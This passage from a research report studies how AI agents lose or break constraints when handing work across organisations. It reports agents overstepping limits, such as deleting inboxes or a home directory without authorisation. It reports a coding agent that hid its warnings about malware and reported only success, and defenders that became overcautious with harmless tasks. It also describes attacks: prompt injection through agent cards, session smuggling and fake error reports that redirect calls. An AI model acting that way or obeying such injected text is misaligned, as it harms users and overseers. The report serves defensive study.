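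The lead agent in that run was GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, and the workers ran on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano. When Sol filled every role, the constraint was weakened or missing in 44.7% of runs, but the agents took a reserved action in fewer than 1%, apparently because Sol is cautious even without the rule. With Nano workers under a Sol lead, the rate of reserved actions in hierarchies rose from 1.0% to 24.9%. As in Sun and colleagues' experiment, the outcome could be safe even when the rule had already been lost. This is a particular concern for A because B chooses the models that do B's work. B could switch to a cheaper model halfway through the audit, and A's condition, which had seemed to hold, would fail.

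There has been at least one serious incident of this kind. Xu and colleagues cite a July 2026 case in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent instead deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the incident and traced it to an agent that had full file-system access that the user's request had not authorised.

Other studies find smaller or different losses. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), one agent briefs another to write software, and in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%) the brief left out a detail that the first agent had. The missing details were names of data fields, not safety rules, but most of the losses occurred in compliance-review tasks. Information can also be lost when the second agent reports back. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), the agent in charge asks another for figures from the World Bank's website.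 The second agent cannot open the page, and the agent in charge will not know this unless it is told. B's agent could likewise return a finished audit without mentioning that it never obtained A's approval.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), which passed information along chains of models instructed to re-encode it faithfully. Strong models lost no appreciable information, while weak ones lost a good deal. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that Sol often dropped constraints, because Sol had to plan the work and select what to include in each team's brief. Together, the results suggest that a capable model can preserve a rule when that is its task, but often fails to when the rule is incidental to another task.

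### Loss inside a single agent

A constraint that arrives intact can still disappear later. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches that limit, the surrounding software replaces the earlier part with a summary. This process, called compaction, works like a handoff from an agent to itself.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that her assistant OpenClaw had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built an experiment around this incident. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the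 summary had left out the instruction to wait.

Wang and colleagues then inserted similar instructions into long conversations and tested several methods of compaction. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. An instruction was more likely to survive if the user marked it as important, repeated it or gave it late in the session, but none of these steps made it survive reliably. The results were little better for real instructions from software projects, where no method kept more than 28.6%.

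*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) links lost rules more directly to what agents do. Seven models never broke a rule while they could see it in full, but they broke it in 30% of episodes after one compaction. In a subset where another model judged whether the rule had survived in the summary, they broke it in 0% of episodes when it had and 38% when it had not.

Chen also separated the model that writes the summary from the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A cautious agent therefore offers limited protection if another model has already left the rule out of the summary.

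Chen also found that compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models can follow the general norms without a reminder because they learned them in training, but their training did not cover A's security review.

The other finding is that compaction weakened rules that arrived as a user's instruction, a memory entry or the output of a tool, but did not weaken the same rules in the system message, a block of text that the operator writes and the software usually preserves. B controls its agent's system message, so A's conditions are likely to arrive in a message or a file, which is part of the text that compaction shortens.

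Both papers propose keeping constraints separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues use a small model to collect each instruction as the user gives it and attach the list after compaction, which preserves over 90% of the instructions. Chen's version, called constraint pinning, reinserts the exact text of the rule each time. It brought violations back to 0% in the main tests and added about 47 tokens.

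However, restating the rule is not always enough. When Wang and colleagues only restated the instruction after compaction in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, probably because some summaries had also changed the task. In the session that the paper prints, the summary wrongly described the task as carrying out deletions rather than suggesting them, which conflicted with the restated rule.

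### Structured handoff records

A structured handoff record applies the same idea between agents. The sender fills in a fixed set of fields rather than relying on a model to include every condition in its prose. *Handoff Debt* (2026) tested such records between coding agents that take over one another's unfinished work. The records list what has changed, what evidence the first agent saw, what remains uncertain and what the next agent should verify. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) adds fields for obligations and unresolved items. Its records point to facts stored where no message can rewrite them, and the receiving agent has to look up those facts and check the obligations itself.

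Sun and colleagues' results offer some support for this approach. Schema-preserving compression, which shortens the handoff but keeps its structure, weakened some blockers but led to no forbidden actions.

But a form does not guarantee that its contents are complete or correct. Xu and colleagues told every supervisor to write its briefs under fixed headings, including one for the limits of the user's authorisation, but the constraints still disappeared. In the immunisation case, a supervisor ignored the form. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) reports that stating constraints explicitly reduces privacy leaks, but that a strict data format did not reliably do better than free text. A fixed format also passes on mistakes. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, once a false value had entered a chain of weak models, it survived in at least 83% of cases whatever the format. If A's agent wrongly enters "approved"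 in the field for the security review, even a well-designed record will pass that error to B unchanged.

A could avoid some of these problems by having ordinary software fill in the four fields from A's policy, so no model has to restate them. B could then pin the record in its agent's context and check each outgoing message against it. Xu and colleagues tested something similar within a single system. A separate component turned the user's original request into a list of rules and compared every tool call with that list, regardless of what the agents wrote in their handoffs. Reserved actions fell in all six model configurations, from 12.5% to 2.0% in the mixed team of Sol and Nano. The average completion rate fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

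That component could read the original request, which A may not want to show B in full. Between two companies, the record would have to replace the request, so the check would not cover anything A leaves out of the record. The record can also become outdated. Reid and colleagues argue that when someone changes or withdraws a permission during a long task, the change must interrupt the agents at work. If A's security team withdraws its approval on the third day of the audit, a record from the first day will not stop B's agent, so A needs a way to reach the agent while it works.

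## How can another organisation's agent override the constraints?

An agent can break a constraint even when it still has the constraint's exact wording. For example, A's agent may send the files for plants 4 and 9 because B's agent asks for them, giving B's message more weight than A's rule.

Researchers have demonstrated this kind of override in three places: the agent card that a client reads before it sends any work, the messages sent after a task opens, and the progress reports that a lead agent uses to decide which agent to call next. Several of the demonstrations come from companies that sell protection against such overrides, and some don't include a success rate.

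### Hidden instructions in an agent card

A client's model has to read at least part of an agent card to decide whether the agent suits the job. In version 1.0 of A2A, a card has 14 fields, and *We Have All the Cards* identifies four that hold free text: the agent's name, description, skills and provider. Whoever publishes the card writes that text, so a hostile provider can put an instruction there, and so can an intruder who has taken over an honest provider's website.

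Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026, demonstrates the attack with a simulated hotel booking. A user gives a booking agent a name, travel dates and payment details. The agent has already collected the cards of outside agents, and its software pastes them word for word into the model's prompt, next to the request and a list of tools. One card's description contains a hidden instruction. The model follows it and sends the whole booking to the attacker's address, then passes the job to the hotel agent as usual. This breaks the constraint that the user's details should go only to the agent making the booking.

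Keysight does not name the model or give a success rate, and it sells CyPerf, a testing product that simulates this attack. Cohen, who works for Zenity, another security company, had already described the same weakness in *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a talk at the 2025 SecTor security conference. The weakness arises when the text of an outside agent's card becomes part of the delegating agent's instructions.

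In Keysight's design, the prompt includes every stored card, so an agent that never gets the job can still affect it. If A stored the cards of five audit firms, hidden text in any one card could reach the model while it prepared the handoff to B.

A card can also influence the choice of agent without containing any instruction. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and Gemini Pro 106 requests for plane tickets and a choice of cards. When one card described a ticketing agent positively and the other negatively, the models chose the positive one about 98% of the time. No real provider would describe itself negatively, but even when the two descriptions were similar in tone, the models chose the more positive one 84% of the time. The models are now old and the test covered only one kind of task, but flattering text could plausibly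 help an impostor take B's place.

Signing cards partly fixes this. A signature confirms that a card is B's, so A can detect one that an intruder has swapped, unless the intruder also has B's signing key. But A2A makes signatures optional, and *We Have All the Cards* points out that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims or instructions. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, notes that B could also change its card after A has approved it. A's software could deal with that by storing the approved version and rejecting any other until someone at A has reviewed it.

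The more direct fix is to treat card text as data. Labelling it as data is not enough, because a language model cannot reliably keep data apart from instructions. A could instead give the cards to a separate model that has no tools and no access to the audit files, and that can return only the ID of the agent it recommends. Ordinary software would then check that ID against A's list of approved partners. Hidden text could still distort the recommendation, but it could not make that model send A's files anywhere.

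Screening can catch some poisoned cards before any of this happens. *We Have All the Cards* tests a system that combines format checks, analysis of suspicious wording and a language model judge. The best judge caught 97.0% of the attacks that the researchers inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a separate set of artificial cards, however, nine judges caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of attacks. Some attacks also include a request for the judge to give a favourable verdict.

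### Extra turns in an open session

Once a task is open, the remote agent may legitimately ask the client questions. In October 2025 Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, showed how a hostile agent can abuse this, and named the technique agent session smuggling. In its demonstrations, a user asks the client, a financial assistant, for a briefing on market news. The client passes the request to the hostile remote agent, a research assistant, which sends extra messages before it answers.

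In one demonstration, these messages look like requests for clarification, and over several exchanges the financial assistant reveals its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the messages lead it to buy ten shares that the user never ordered. Both times, the user receives the expected news briefing, and an ordinary chat window would show nothing else.

The client wrongly trusts every message in an open task as though it served that task. As a result, it breaks its constraints to keep the user's data private and to trade only on the user's orders. Palo Alto Networks, which sells products intended to stop this attack, found no flaw in A2A itself. It reported no success rate and had not seen the attack in real use. It considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents, which makes this path the most specific to work between organisations.

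A hostile agent can read each reply and try again, whereas a line hidden in a document has only one chance to work. Small tests by Qiao and colleagues suggest that repeated requests are more likely to succeed. An agent guarding a secret never revealed it in five runs with a single request, but revealed it in three of five when asked up to 15 times. The tests used a small model, Llama 3 8B, and the requests came from the user's side, so the results do not show how often a partner's agent would succeed.

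Palo Alto Networks ranks confirmation outside the session as the best fix. When the agent tries to do something sensitive, the surrounding software pauses it and asks a person for approval through a channel the model cannot influence, such as a phone notification. In the audit case, someone at A would see that the agent was about to send the folders for plants 4 and 9 to B. The software should generate that notice from the action itself, because an agent writing the notice might describe the missing permission as a formality, as the models did in Sun and colleagues' handoffs. A would also have to limit these requests to actions that matter, because people who receive too many may start approving them unread.

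Palo Alto Networks also recommends "context grounding", in which software compares each incoming message with the user's original request and ends the session if the conversation strays. This would probably catch a share purchase in the middle of a news briefing. It would help A much less, because a request for more maintenance files fits the subject of an audit. B's agent might even make this request in good faith, because B's usual method covers several plants.

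### Reports that redirect the next call

In many systems a lead agent, often called an orchestrator, relies on the other agents' progress reports to decide which agent should act next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that hostile content can exploit this reliance even if every agent in the system is honest.

Researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with four models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 families. In the attack, a user asks the system to open a web page whose text imitates an error report. The agent that reads the page passes the text along, and the system treats it as a real error report. The system then calls an agent that can run code, and that agent runs the attacker's program. The reading agent has become a confused deputy, because the attacker's request now appears to come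 from a trusted agent. This breaks the constraint against running code from untrusted sources.

Averaged over the models, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the set-up. Success rates for individual combinations of model and set-up ranged from 2% to 100%. GPT-4o never ran a harmful program of this kind when the user asked for it directly, but it did so in 58% to 90% of attempts when the request came through the web page. In several runs, a coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but reported only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then told it to run the program.

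Triedman and colleagues did not test agents from a second organisation, and the models they used are now old. Between companies, the partner itself could send the false report. For example, B's agent might report that its upload link has failed and that A's mailing agent should send the files instead. A's orchestrator cannot inspect B's systems to check whether the link failed.

Organisation A can limit the damage by deciding in advance which of its agents a given task may reach. If the audit task can call only the agent that reads the plant 7 folder, an error report cannot redirect it to the mailing agent. Triedman and colleagues tested no defences, so they did not measure how much this restriction would help in their set-ups or how much work it would leave unfinished. The security firm Trail of Bits published its own demonstrations of redirected calls in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in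 your PajaMAS* (July 2025).

### Do models obey other agents more readily than people?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Dark Side of LLMs* that models obey other agents more readily than they obey people, which would make all of these attacks easier. They tried to get models to install a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. The request reached each model directly, through hidden text in a document, or in a message from another agent. The July 2025 version of the paper covers 17 models, and a later version covers 18.

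| How the request arrived | Models that complied, July 2025 version | Models that complied, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Directly in the prompt | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Hidden in a document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| From another agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The 82.4% figure is the share of models that obeyed another agent, including some that had also obeyed the direct request. Seven of the 17 models complied with the direct request and only one resisted all three routes, so between seven and nine models, about half, must have refused the direct request but obeyed another agent.

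In the later version, the contrast almost disappears because nearly every model also complied when asked directly. The remaining difference comes from three models that resisted at least one of the other routes but complied with another agent. The later version also counts a model as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts succeeded, so its percentages show how many models can fail rather than how often they fail.

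The difference may also come from the agents' instructions. In the July 2025 version, the direct test asked the model to judge whether the text was malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe. The agent that received a message from another agent was told only to carry out the instructions and return the result. The experiment therefore shows that an agent set up to take orders from other agents will take harmful ones, but it is weaker evidence that models trust a message because it comes from an agent. Organisation A could give its own agent a more sceptical role.

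The agents' tools also mattered. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the test on three models with a tool that could only check network connections. None of the agents ran the harmful command when another agent sent it, but all three did when given a more flexible tool. A narrow tool can thus block a harmful command even when the model's judgement does not, provided the tool has no option that lets it do something else.

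Neither version includes a model released after July 2025, so the figures do not describe the models that companies use in late 2026. Both agents also belonged to one system, so the experiment did not test whether a model treats another company's agent more cautiously.

### What has happened in deployed products

Incidents and product flaws since 2025 show parts of this problem, though none of the cases below is a full example of one company's agent overriding another's rules.

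The closest match to a redirected call comes from ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage support tickets. In 2025 the security company AppOmni tested Now Assist, ServiceNow's system of AI agents. A user with few privileges wrote an instruction into a ticket. When an administrator had an agent process that ticket, the agent called a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's ticket. Both agents acted with the administrator's rights, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on.

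By default, Now Assist put agents in the same team and let them find one another. ServiceNow told AppOmni that this was intended, and it clarified its documentation. AppOmni advises customers to separate weak agents from powerful ones and to require human approval for sensitive steps. It also sells a defence, AgentGuard, which it launched in November 2025 (AppOmni, 2025). Both agents worked for the same customer, and the boundary crossed was between two users, so the case is only an analogy for a handoff between companies.

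A later ServiceNow flaw was closer to an attack across organisations, because it involved the connectors that let outside agents reach ServiceNow's own. Every customer's connectors shipped with the same secret, and they required only an employee's email address to link an outsider to that employee's account. AppOmni found that an attacker with the secret and an administrator's email address could impersonate the administrator and direct a ServiceNow agent to create a new account with full privileges. ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week of AppOmni's report in October 2025, and MITRE published its entry in the public register of software flaws, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), in January. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

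Although the connectors existed to let other organisations' agents in, the attacker needed only an ordinary failure to check identity, and did not have to control an agent or persuade one that it was acting for a partner. The agent made the result worse because it could create almost any record it was told to.

Salesloft's chat agent, Drift, held access tokens for its customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, which stores records of sales and clients. According to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, attackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft to export large amounts of data from many companies in August 2025, then searched it for passwords and keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. The attackers used the tokens themselves and no agent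 handed work to another, so the case supports giving tokens narrower access but is not evidence that agents override one another's rules.

Google had a similar case in 2026, in the public code repository for its Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. One agent sorted code contributions from anyone, while a more powerful agent took commands only from trusted members of the project. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how text in a contribution could lead the sorting agent to post such a command. The powerful agent accepted the command because the sorting agent's account had trusted status. Days after Lisichkin discovered this, Google added another pair of agents with the same weakness, this time with valuable credentials within reach.

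Lisichkin's employer, Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. Lisichkin ran the attack on a copy of the set-up, and Google then deleted the vulnerable workflows, according to the OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026). Google paid no reward for the first report, arguing that a person would still have had to accept the malicious code. Both agents were Google's, so this too is only an analogy for an attack between organisations. But it shows that checking an agent's identity does little good if an outsider can influence what the agent writes.

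OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. That incident crossed a real boundary between organisations, but no agent at Hugging Face had accepted a task from OpenAI. In September, Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026) reported that Dave Gerry, head of the security company Bugcrowd, predicted agents would commonly be hacked. The article noted that many known cases involved agents acting in unintended ways, not hacking each other.

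The lack of confirmed cases between companies is only mildly reassuring. Few companies' agents exchange work yet, so there is little to attack, and a user who receives the expected news briefing has no reason to report a problem.

### Is this just prompt injection?

A sceptic could call these attacks prompt injection under new names. That is largely right for poisoned cards and for the web pages in Triedman and colleagues' experiment, since both fit the usual definition. Triedman and colleagues argue that theirs is a different kind of attack because it targets the messages that coordinate a system instead of a single agent's reasoning, and because earlier injection texts almost never worked on the same systems. But they tested only three earlier texts, so the result may show only that the wording of an injection matters a great deal.

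Messages from a partner are harder to classify than text on a web page. A can tell its agent to ignore all instructions it finds on web pages, but B's agent can legitimately ask for a missing log or a clearer description of a machine. A's agent has to grant some of B's requests and refuse others, and a filter that removed every instruction from B's messages would make the audit impossible.

Involving a second organisation also removes remedies that a single owner has. Google controlled both agents in its repository, so it could give each a separate account, read the records of both and rewrite either one's instructions. A and B have no common authority that vouches for the identities of both companies' agents and staff, so each has to decide how the other's identities correspond to its own. Those decisions can go badly wrong, as when ServiceNow relied on an email address.

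Organisations A and B also have no common log. Palo Alto Networks could reconstruct its attack from both sides because it ran both agents. A's log would record that B's agent asked for the files for plants 4 and 9, but not why. A hostile agent, a hijacked one and an honest one with a badly written audit method could all send the same message.

A also cannot change the instructions B's agent follows. If B's agent keeps asking for files it should not have, A can complain to B, refuse the requests or end the session. A can also make its own agent harder to persuade, but must do this without knowing what B's agent has been told to ask for next.

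## How do permitted answers combine into a forbidden disclosure?

An agent can follow its rules in every answer and still help an outsider learn a secret, because the outsider can combine its answers with another agent's. Ko and colleagues give the example of a company whose policy forbids revealing anyone's exact salary. An outside contractor asks its payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department and gets a figure. The contractor then asks the HR agent who earns the most there and gets a name. Neither agent linked a name to a salary, but the contractor now knows exactly what that person earns.

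In compositional leakage, several answers together disclose a secret that none of them reveals alone. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls this aggregation inference and describes it as unsolved in the general case. It is hard to prevent because permission to see each piece of data does not determine whether someone may know what can be inferred from all the pieces together.

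### Why the usual checks pass both answers

Role-based access control gives each job role a set of permissions. It can keep contractors out of the salary table while letting them request department statistics, which include maximums. It can also let them ask the HR agent about the department's staff. Both of the contractor's requests are within these permissions, so the access check allows them.

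A filter that reads one reply at a time also misses the disclosure. It could look for a name next to a salary, but the payroll agent's reply contains only a number and the HR agent's contains only a name.

A more careful filter would also consider who will receive the information. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, tested one on 485 scenarios in which agents passed sensitive values to one another during ordinary work. It cut the share of values disclosed to the wrong recipient from 96.7% to about 29%, and nearly all the remaining failures involved values the filter did not detect. In the payroll case, the filter would have no such value to detect, because no single message contains the secret.

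The company could ban questions about maximums, because the highest salary in a group is always someone's exact salary. That would stop this pair of questions, but the contractor could still work out a salary from averages.

### Inference from averages

Suppose the company's agents may report an average salary only for groups of at least five people. The AI research department has ten members, and the contractor knows that one of them, Dana, joined this month. The contractor asks for the average salary of the whole department, and then for the average among people who joined before this month:

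- For all ten members the average is $60,000, so their salaries total 10 × $60,000 = $600,000.
- For the nine members other than Dana the average is $58,000, so their salaries total 9 × $58,000 = $522,000.

Dana therefore earns the difference, $78,000. Both groups have more than five members, so the rule permits both answers.

Database researchers have long studied such attacks on statistical databases, and they call the defences inference control. In the best-known attack, which uses a "tracker", the asker starts with a group too small to ask about, adds other people until the database accepts the query, and then uses another query to subtract the added people from the result.

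One countermeasure is query auditing, in which the database records every answer it gives and refuses any new one that would expose an individual. Each average is an equation in the ten unknown salaries. The database would refuse the contractor's second question because the answer, combined with the first, would determine one of those salaries.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that auditing cannot be applied directly to agents. A statistical database holds fixed records and answers numerical queries, whereas an agent draws on changing sources and replies in ordinary language, so nobody can list all the unknowns in advance. Auditing also needs a complete record of past answers. If the payroll agent and the HR agent kept separate records, neither would contain both of the answers that together exposed the salary.

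### What differential privacy promises and costs

Differential privacy avoids having to predict which answers someone will combine. It adds random noise to each answer so that no one person's record can affect it much. Formally, let *D* and *D′* be two versions of a database that differ in one person's record. A method *M* of answering queries is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible answers *S*:

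P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

If ε is small, any answer is almost as likely with Dana's record as without it, so the answer says little about Dana.

By the composition rule, if one answer is ε₁-private and another is ε₂-private, someone who has both can gain at most a factor of e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the two limits add. A company can therefore set a total privacy budget, deduct each answer's ε from it, and stop answering when the budget runs out. The guarantee holds however the asker combines the answers and whatever else they already know.

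This protection makes answers less accurate. Suppose salaries range from zero to $200,000, so one person can change a group's total by at most $200,000. A standard method adds noise to the total with an average size of $200,000 / ε. With ε = 1 and ten people, the reported average is typically wrong by $20,000. If the company answers two questions within the same total privacy budget, each gets ε = 0.5 and the typical error doubles to about $40,000. With twenty questions it reaches $400,000, which makes the answers worthless. For a single question about 10,000 employees at ε = 1, the typical error is only $20.

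Differential privacy therefore suits statistics about large groups much better than the questions agents ask one another. In the audit example, A wants to hide a single fact, which remote-access product it uses at plant 7, and enough noise to hide that fact would make any answer about it useless. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) add that an agent may issue many queries in one session, and that budgeting across a session remains an open problem. No one has yet worked out how to combine a differential-privacy budget with an agent's other protections, such as access rules, into one guarantee.

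### Splitting a secret among several agents

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (September 2025) measured compositional leakage among language agents. They built 119 scenarios in which several "defender" agents each hold a different table of harmless-looking data. An attacking agent questions them one at a time and tries to combine their answers into a fact that no single table contains. They also included harmless tasks that require combining answers in the same way, because a defender that refused everything would protect every secret but be useless.

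In one scenario, the attacker, Alice, wants to know who took company-funded flights to Honolulu. Alice already has notes that link employee ID numbers to flights. One defender can provide the payment method for each ID, another can match IDs to names and departments, and a third can say who approved each trip. Alice joins the answers by ID number and learns that Jane Smith from marketing flew on a company voucher approved by Manager B.

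Patil and colleagues compared six ways of instructing the defenders:

- With plain step-by-step reasoning, a defender considers only its own table and the question.
- In the next version, it also receives a description of the combination of data that nobody should obtain.
- A further version adds a history of the attacker's questions.
- The theory-of-mind defence, named after the human ability to work out what others know and want, asks the defender to infer the attacker's goal from the whole series of questions. The defender blocks a question if the series seems aimed at all or most of the forbidden combination.
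- In self-voting, one defender judges the question several times and blocks it if any of its judgements favours blocking.
- In the consensus defence, all the defenders vote using a pooled record of what the attacker has asked and been told. A single vote to block is enough.

In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of sensitive cases blocked and the second is the percentage of harmless tasks completed.

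| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Plus the forbidden combination | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Plus the question history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
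| Consensus | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

For two of the models, the plain defence was even weaker than it looks. Patil and colleagues count a case as blocked if the attacker fails to reach the secret for any reason. Qwen3-32B blocked 31.1% of sensitive cases, but 31.1% of the harmless tasks also failed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, both figures were 34.1%. These defenders were no better at stopping sensitive combinations than harmless ones, and in many of the "blocked" cases the attacker may have made a mistake.

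Giving these two models the forbidden combination and the question history made little difference until the instructions also told them to reason about the attacker's goal. GPT-5 blocked 92.1% of sensitive cases with only the combination and the history, and it completed as many harmless tasks as before.

The theory-of-mind defence blocked many more sensitive cases, but it also made the defenders overcautious with harmless requests. Completion of harmless tasks fell by 11.8 percentage points for Qwen3-32B, 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 for GPT-5. Under the consensus defence, all three models completed slightly more harmless tasks than with plain reasoning. The Honolulu case suggests why. Under the theory-of-mind defence, the defenders refused Alice's questions from the start. With the consensus defence's pooled record, they could allow the question about payments and block the later ones about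 names and approvals, whose answers would have completed the forbidden disclosure.

Small differences between the defences may not mean much. Self-voting should block at least as often as a single judgement based on the same information, yet GPT-5 blocked 81.1% of cases with self-voting and 92.1% with a single judgement, perhaps because of prompt wording or chance. Even the best combination of model and defence in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the consensus defence, handled both a sensitive case and its harmless counterpart correctly in only 61.8% of pairs.

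### How the supplied plan affects the estimate

The experimenters gave the attacker a correct plan for each scenario, derived from the known solution, so it only had to turn the plan into questions. Patil and colleagues say this approximates an upper bound on leakage, since a real attacker might not realise which pieces fit together. The tables also shared ID numbers, which made the answers easy to join. The breach rate of nearly 69% for Qwen3-32B is therefore not a forecast of what would happen to a company that used the model.

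The bound applies only to planning. The attacker in every test was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model. A stronger model might phrase its questions less suspiciously or make better use of incomplete answers.

Finding a plan may also be easier than the experiment implies. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites an attack that breaks a request into subtasks that look harmless but together violate a security policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that agents could identify people by combining other available information with weak clues, none of which named anyone. Making such connections once took skill and patience, which kept many attackers away.

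### Tests on newer models

The closest test on newer models has no attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025, since updated with more recent models) gave a single agent an ordinary task and several tools. Each tool returned something the task needed along with a fragment of a secret. In the paper's illustration, an employee asks an assistant to prepare an expense report for a manager. The assistant finds a restaurant bill, a lunch appointment, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. It tells the manager that the employee may be looking for another job.

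Across 1,000 such tasks, six models completed 98.0% on average but stated the secret in 88.6%. GPT-5.4 stated it in 86.4%. The agents stated the secret more often when it had more fragments, from 78.7% of tasks with two fragments to 93.4% with five. Four of the models stated it somewhat less often when they reasoned before answering, in 81.4% of tasks. Adding an instruction to disclose only what the task required lowered this rate to 69.8%.

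These figures do not mean that newer models are worse than GPT-5 was in the experiment by Patil and colleagues, because the conditions differed. In that experiment, each defender saw only its own table and, in most versions, knew which combination was forbidden. In the tests by Qiao, Liu and colleagues, one agent had all the fragments, but nobody had told it that the conclusion was sensitive, and it failed to judge this for itself. Giving an agent more of the information is therefore not enough if it does not recognise what it must protect.

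Leakage was much lower in a test of agents with long-term memory. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, created 288 cases in which a user's separate conversations jointly reveal something private, such as attendance at a counselling programme. They then gave the agent an unrelated task and told it not to volunteer private facts. The agent disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases across six memory systems, and in 22.9% when given the full conversations. The test used a stricter criterion, counting a case only if at least two of three answers stated the full secret, including the place and date. The main results also come from one small model, Qwen3.5-9B.

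Yang and colleagues also removed the clues that linked conversations, such as shared identifiers, but left the sensitive details visible. This could change whether the agent stated the secret. A could do the same with the public summary of its audit. The outsider in that example learns about plant 7 by matching a product name in B's answer to one in A's old tender. If the summary described the product's weakness without giving its name, the two answers would no longer connect, and A would not have to withdraw the tender.

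### Defenders in different companies

The consensus defence relies on a pooled record that A and B would find hard to create. Each would have to show the other who had questioned its agents, what they had asked and what they had learned. B's records would also cover its other clients. Ko and colleagues note that legal and privacy rules forbid sharing logs wholesale between organisations. Pooling would also give each company a veto over the other's answers, since one vote is enough to block. An overcautious agent at B could stop A's agent from answering A's own customers.

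The theory-of-mind defence may have the same problem, although it involves no vote. The defender has to consider the attacker's whole series of questions, and its prompt lists the earlier ones. If an attacker put one question to A and another to B, neither company's list would include both.

In the version closest to two companies that keep separate records, each defender knows the forbidden combination but has no question history. GPT-5 blocked 75.9% of sensitive cases in this version, while Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked only about a third.

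Even that version assumes that both companies know what to protect. For B's agent to guard against the plant 7 disclosure, A would have to tell B that one particular product's weakness must not be linked to plant 7. That would reveal the weak point to B, which may not need to know it. A could describe the forbidden combination more vaguely, such as "any link between a product and a site", but B's agent would then refuse a larger number of harmless questions.

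### The semantic firewall

Ko and colleagues propose a session-level semantic firewall to detect split questions. A separate language model follows the whole conversation among the agents through a sliding window of recent text and builds a graph of the people, organisations and numbers mentioned, with policy labels such as "salary-individual". Ko and colleagues would train the model on examples to recognise when a new message, combined with earlier ones, breaks a rule. The firewall would then remove the offending part or ask for clarification.

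In the payroll case, the graph would already contain the department's highest salary when the HR agent prepared its reply. Adding a name would link a person to a salary, so the firewall would remove the name. Both agents belong to the same company, which can let one firewall read both conversations. However, Ko and colleagues have not built or tested the system.

A contractor could try to get around it by waiting until the first answer had dropped out of the window, or by using a different account for each question. *Leaks by Installments* (2026) simulated students trying to get a complete solution from an AI tutor in pieces over several sessions. A limit that reset with each session let about 33% of these attempts succeed, however strict it was.

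The problem is harder when the answers come from different companies, because A's firewall can read what A's agent says but not a conversation between the outsider and B's agent. Ko and colleagues write that countermeasures for attacks spanning several domains remain "largely unexplored". They warn that unless the companies share context across the boundary, violations may occur that neither side can reconstruct afterwards. They suggest that companies train their firewalls on shared, anonymised examples of past leaks, protected by differential privacy. This could help A's firewall recognise a split question, but it would not reveal what B's agent had just told the outsider.

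### Measuring the leak

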